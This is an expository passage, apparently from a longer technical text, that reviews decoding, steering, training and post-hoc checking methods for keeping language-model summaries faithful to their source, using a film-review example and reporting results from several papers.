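A developer with access to a model's token scores can change how it chooses words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*, which runs the model twice for every token. One run receives the request, the source and the summary so far. The other receives the same input without the source. The program then gives each possible token the score

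$$(1+a)\,s_{\text{with}} - a\,s_{\text{without}},$$

where $s_{\text{with}}$ and $s_{\text{without}}$ are its scores in the two runs and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $a$ is zero, the model writes as usual. Tokens that the source makes much more likely gain, and tokens that the model would favor anyway lose.

To see how this could keep out a remembered name, suppose the summary has already named the film, which makes "Gaga" likely even without the review. The competing phrase is "the singer", which we treat as a single token, and $a$ is 1.

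| Candidate | Score with review | Score without review | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gaga" | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| "the singer" | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Ordinary decoding slightly favors "Gaga". After the adjustment, the odds are $e^{1.1}$, or about 3 to 1, in favor of "the singer".

If the summary hasn't named the film, "Gaga" might score −1.0 without the review, because nothing else in the input suggests Lady Gaga. The plot in the review identifies the film and raises the name's score to 3.0. Its adjusted score is then $2 \times 3.0 - (-1.0) = 7.0$, compared with 4.6 for "the singer". The odds of "Gaga" over "the singer" rise from about 1.2:1 to about 11:1, so the method makes the unsupported name more likely.

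The formula raises the score of any word that the source makes more likely, whether the source supports the word or is only associated with it. A review that identifies a film makes words more likely in both ways. This suggests that the method could strengthen the title, which the model would be unlikely to produce without the review, but then do little about the cast. Once the title is in the summary, the cast may be about equally likely with and without the review. If each token gets the same score $s$ in both runs, the adjustment changes nothing, because $(1+a)s - as = s$.

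This limit follows from the formula, and the numbers are invented. The closest published example, from Shi and colleagues, involves a different kind of error. An article about the death of an Irish actor calls him Lally and lists his roles. With ordinary decoding, a model called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82. With context-aware decoding, it called him "Actor Lally" and gave no age. The actor was Mick Lally, who died at 64, so the method removed two false additions. The formula suggests it might be less effective at keeping out his correct first name. The roles in the article identify him, so a model that had learned about him would give "Mick" a much higher probability with the article than without it.

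### How much context-aware decoding helps, and what it costs

Context-aware decoding makes news summaries more faithful overall, at least according to an automatic classifier. Shi and colleagues set $a$ to 0.5 and found that the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's faithfulness score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and from 47.7 to 66.4 on the BBC collection. All eight models they tested improved on both datasets.

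Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the work with eight models, including four that the original study had not used in any version. He added two collections, one about public debates and one about biomedical research, in which each summary must answer a question. The table gives averages across the models. "Overlap" is the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and roughly indicates how much of the expected content it includes.

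| Collection | Faithfulness, $a=0$ | Faithfulness, $a=0.5$ | Overlap, $a=0$ | Overlap, $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 85.2 | 87.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| BBC | 50.1 | 58.1 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| Debates | 32.7 | 38.7 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| Biomedical | 89.1 | 93.3 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The average loss of overlap was small, but some models lost more. On the debates, the overlap score of the 11-billion-weight Flan-T5 fell from 20.6 to 16.2 with $a$ at 0.3, while its faithfulness score rose from 33.9 to 43.0. Overlap can fall without any loss of useful content. Most of the BBC's own opening sentences contain facts missing from the articles, so a model that correctly leaves such facts out will match those sentences less well.

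The second run also slows generation, from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token in Xu's test. Neither study measured true and false additions separately, so the gains could come mainly from removing errors like "Pat Lally" and distortions of what the article says.

The method can make the output much worse when the model's memory matches the source. A correct word may then score highly in both runs, and subtracting the second score can leave a worse word with the highest score. Zhou and colleagues measured this with $a$ at 1, twice the value that Shi and colleagues used for summaries. Their own method, DCRD, first uses a small classifier to predict from the model's attention whether the source and the model's memory conflict. It adjusts the scores only if a conflict is predicted, and by an amount that varies with the model's attention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For an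 altered passage, the correct answer is the substitute.

| Model and passages | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | DCRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, altered | 36.5 | 47.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, unaltered trivia | 81.4 | 58.5 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, altered | 47.2 | 56.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unaltered trivia | 88.6 | 55.8 | 88.0 |
| Mistral 7B, altered | 45.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| Mistral 7B, unaltered trivia | 75.3 | 23.3 | 77.6 |

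DCRD avoids nearly all of the damage but takes about twice as long per answer as context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding could do the same damage to a summary when a reviewer states a fact the model learned in training. For example, if a reviewer does name Lady Gaga, it could make the model less likely to repeat her name.

DCRD may do little about facts that a review leaves out. A review that names no actors doesn't contradict the model's memory of the cast. If the classifier correctly finds no conflict, DCRD uses ordinary decoding, which is how the name got into the summary.

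### Steering the model's internal state

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal state instead of its final scores. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, gave each model questions it could answer from memory, first alone and then after a passage with a different answer. They averaged the internal states at the end of each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The result, $v$, points from reliance on the passage toward reliance on memory. To steer a model, they replaced its state $h$ at the end of a prompt with

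$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ steers the model toward memory, and a negative one steers it toward the passage. They chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction and made the change only there.

Steering models toward the passage made them give the substituted answer more often when the passage had been altered. The share rose from 49.4 to 55.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.7 to 56.0 percent for Qwen3 8B, and by 13 and 14 points for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. On a second set of misleading passages, the steered models still gave the passage's answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time.

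The same direction helped with other tasks that depend on supplied text, including some where the text didn't contradict the models' memory. It raised scores by 5 to 20 points on answering questions from retrieved documents that contained deliberate errors. Most gains on long conversations and detailed instructions were only a few points.

The unsteered model correctly answered every question that had no conflicting passage, but steering it toward the passage lowered its accuracy on these questions to between 85.5 and 91.7 percent, depending on the dataset. Failing to recall a fact could be an advantage when summarizing a review. But accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between giving no answer and giving a wrong one, and replacing the right cast with a wrong one would be worse than not steering the model at all.

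Lou and colleagues did not include summaries in their tests. The closest evidence comes from Islam and colleagues, who used a similar intervention and cut hallucinated responses by about a fifth on a set that included summaries. Steering also requires access to a model's internal state, which developers generally don't have when they use a model through a company's online service.

### Training on altered passages

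Training can make a model follow its source without extra work each time it writes. One approach trains the model on passages that contradict what it remembers. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a large collection of these from 174,640 questions and their accompanying passages for *Faithfulness-QA*. Their software looked for a name, date, number or place that matched the answer, then replaced it throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the actor David Soul comes from Amritsar instead of Chicago, and the model should learn to answer "Amritsar".

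The process produced 99,094 examples, but replacing words automatically has side effects. The passage about Soul places Amritsar in Illinois and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". In another published example, the question is which island group uses the rufiyaa. The intended answer is "Sri Lanka", but the printed version of the altered passage still has "Maldives". This may only be a misprint, but if the dataset contains the same error, the example would teach a model to give an answer that the passage contradicts. The researchers checked 200 examples automatically and found no faults, but all 200 came from the half of the collection that doesn't include this question.

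Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so the effect of doing so is unknown. However, Longpre and colleagues greatly reduced a model's reliance on memory by training it on similar examples, so the approach can work well when the source text conflicts with what the model has memorized.

Faithfulness-QA is less suited to teaching a model what to do when the source omits a fact. Every passage contains the answer, so a model could learn to copy a substituted answer perfectly and still name Lady Gaga when a review names nobody. The dataset also excludes answers that aren't names, dates or numbers, which was the most common reason for dropping a question, so it offers no practice with opinions. To teach a model to leave out facts the source doesn't give, the training data would need reviews that lack a cast list, paired with summaries that also lack one.

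### Training on preferred summaries

Preference training can provide such examples, because its training pairs can include a summary rejected for adding something. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) started with faithful summaries and made a worse version of each. Software found the names in a summary, a language model replaced them with false ones, and the researchers then added unsupported material to one or more sentences. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the original summary more likely than the altered one.

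The next table gives results for four sizes of Qwen2.5. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, according to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also rated completeness from 1 to 5 by comparing each summary with a reference.

| Model size | Faithfulness before training | After training on good summaries only | After DPO | Completeness before training | Completeness after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
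| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.80 |

Preference training helped the smallest model most. For the two largest, training on good summaries alone worked just as well. Completeness barely fell for one model and rose for the others, so the gains in faithfulness did not come from leaving out useful content. Such omissions could have explained the gains, because Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to be more faithful.

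The choice of rejected summaries also mattered. The smallest model scored 0.77 when the rejected summaries had false names and an addition to a single sentence. It scored 0.71 with false names alone, slightly below its score before training, and 0.71 again with heavier additions. The researchers suspect that heavily altered summaries differ so much in style that the model learns the style instead of faithfulness. The differences in score are small, but they suggest that training against misstatements does not necessarily reduce additions.

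The injected names were false, but the facts a model adds when summarizing a review are often true. Training on them might therefore teach a model to avoid implausible details but still add a correct cast list. GPT-4o's scores might not reveal this, because model judges tend to accept true additions. Training on rejected summaries that contain correct but unsupported titles and casts would address the problem more directly.

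### Matching quotations exactly

A program can also check a finished summary. If the model has to quote the source for every detail, the program can search the source for each quotation without any knowledge of films.

*Story Ribbons* (Yeh, Menon and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses this check and charts characters and themes in literary works. A language model described each character's emotions in a scene and quoted the text as evidence. The model sometimes invented a quotation or altered one, for instance by changing it from the third person to the first. The program kept only quotations that exactly matched the text and replaced the rest with a short explanation written by the model.

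Across 36 works, the share of genuine quotations averaged 97 percent for plays, 90 percent for stories a model wrote for the test, and 85 percent for the other works. The share was 94 percent for quotations about themes and 79 percent for those about characters. It did not differ significantly between famous and lesser-known works, so remembering a famous text apparently had little effect.

An exact match proves only that the words are in the source. A model could quote "I cried" as evidence that the reviewer loved Lady Gaga, and the quotation would pass. A person or another model then has to check whether the words imply the claim. The replacement explanations in *Story Ribbons* have no supporting quotation, so a reader who wants only supported statements would need the program to leave those cases blank.

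The check can also discard supported details. If a model writes "I wept" where the reviewer wrote "I cried", an exact search rejects the quotation even though the reviewer reported crying. Asking the model to try again would recover some of these details. For a three-sentence review, the program could avoid the problem by numbering the sentences and having the model cite a number.

### Removing or rewriting unsupported claims

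Claim checking finds more kinds of unsupported detail than a search for quotations, but the program still has to handle the claims that fail. Deleting whole sentences can remove too much. In the invented summary of the *A Star Is Born* review, deleting the first sentence would remove the title, the cast and the invented opinion, but also the only reaction the reviewer reported. Belem and colleagues tried cleaning up finished summaries and found that even methods that discard individual points lose relevant facts.

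Rewriting the sentence as "The reviewer cried" would keep the supported part. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that does this for summaries of medical notes. The system selects important sentences from a note and drafts a summary from them. It then flags any summary sentence for which the model's attention to the note was low, or which a second check finds the note doesn't support. The instructions for the second check forbid using medical knowledge or plausible inference. The system rewrites the flagged sentences and repeats the process until the results settle or it reaches a set limit.

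In a survey, 23 people compared drafts with revised summaries for three notes and rated the severity of the hallucinations from 1 to 5. The average ratings fell from 3.74 to 1.91 for a psychiatric note, from 3.91 to 2.09 for a heart and lung note, and from 4.13 to 1.96 for a cancer note. Each draft contained hallucinations, so these three cases don't show how much the system would improve a typical summary.

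A language model rated the system's summaries against those of Llama 3.2 3B on a larger set of hospital notes. The system's summaries had a lower hallucination rating (1.88 versus 2.11) and were slightly more complete (3.43 versus 3.25), but they were less readable, with a coherence rating of 3.88 versus 4.38. Selecting sentences before drafting could also remove content that no later step restores, although the completeness ratings do not suggest a large loss.

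The attention test may have the same weakness as context-aware decoding. A model that recognizes *A Star Is Born* from a review could attend closely to the plot while writing "Lady Gaga", so the name could pass. The system would then depend on its second check, which has to reject the name even if the checking model can also identify the film's star.
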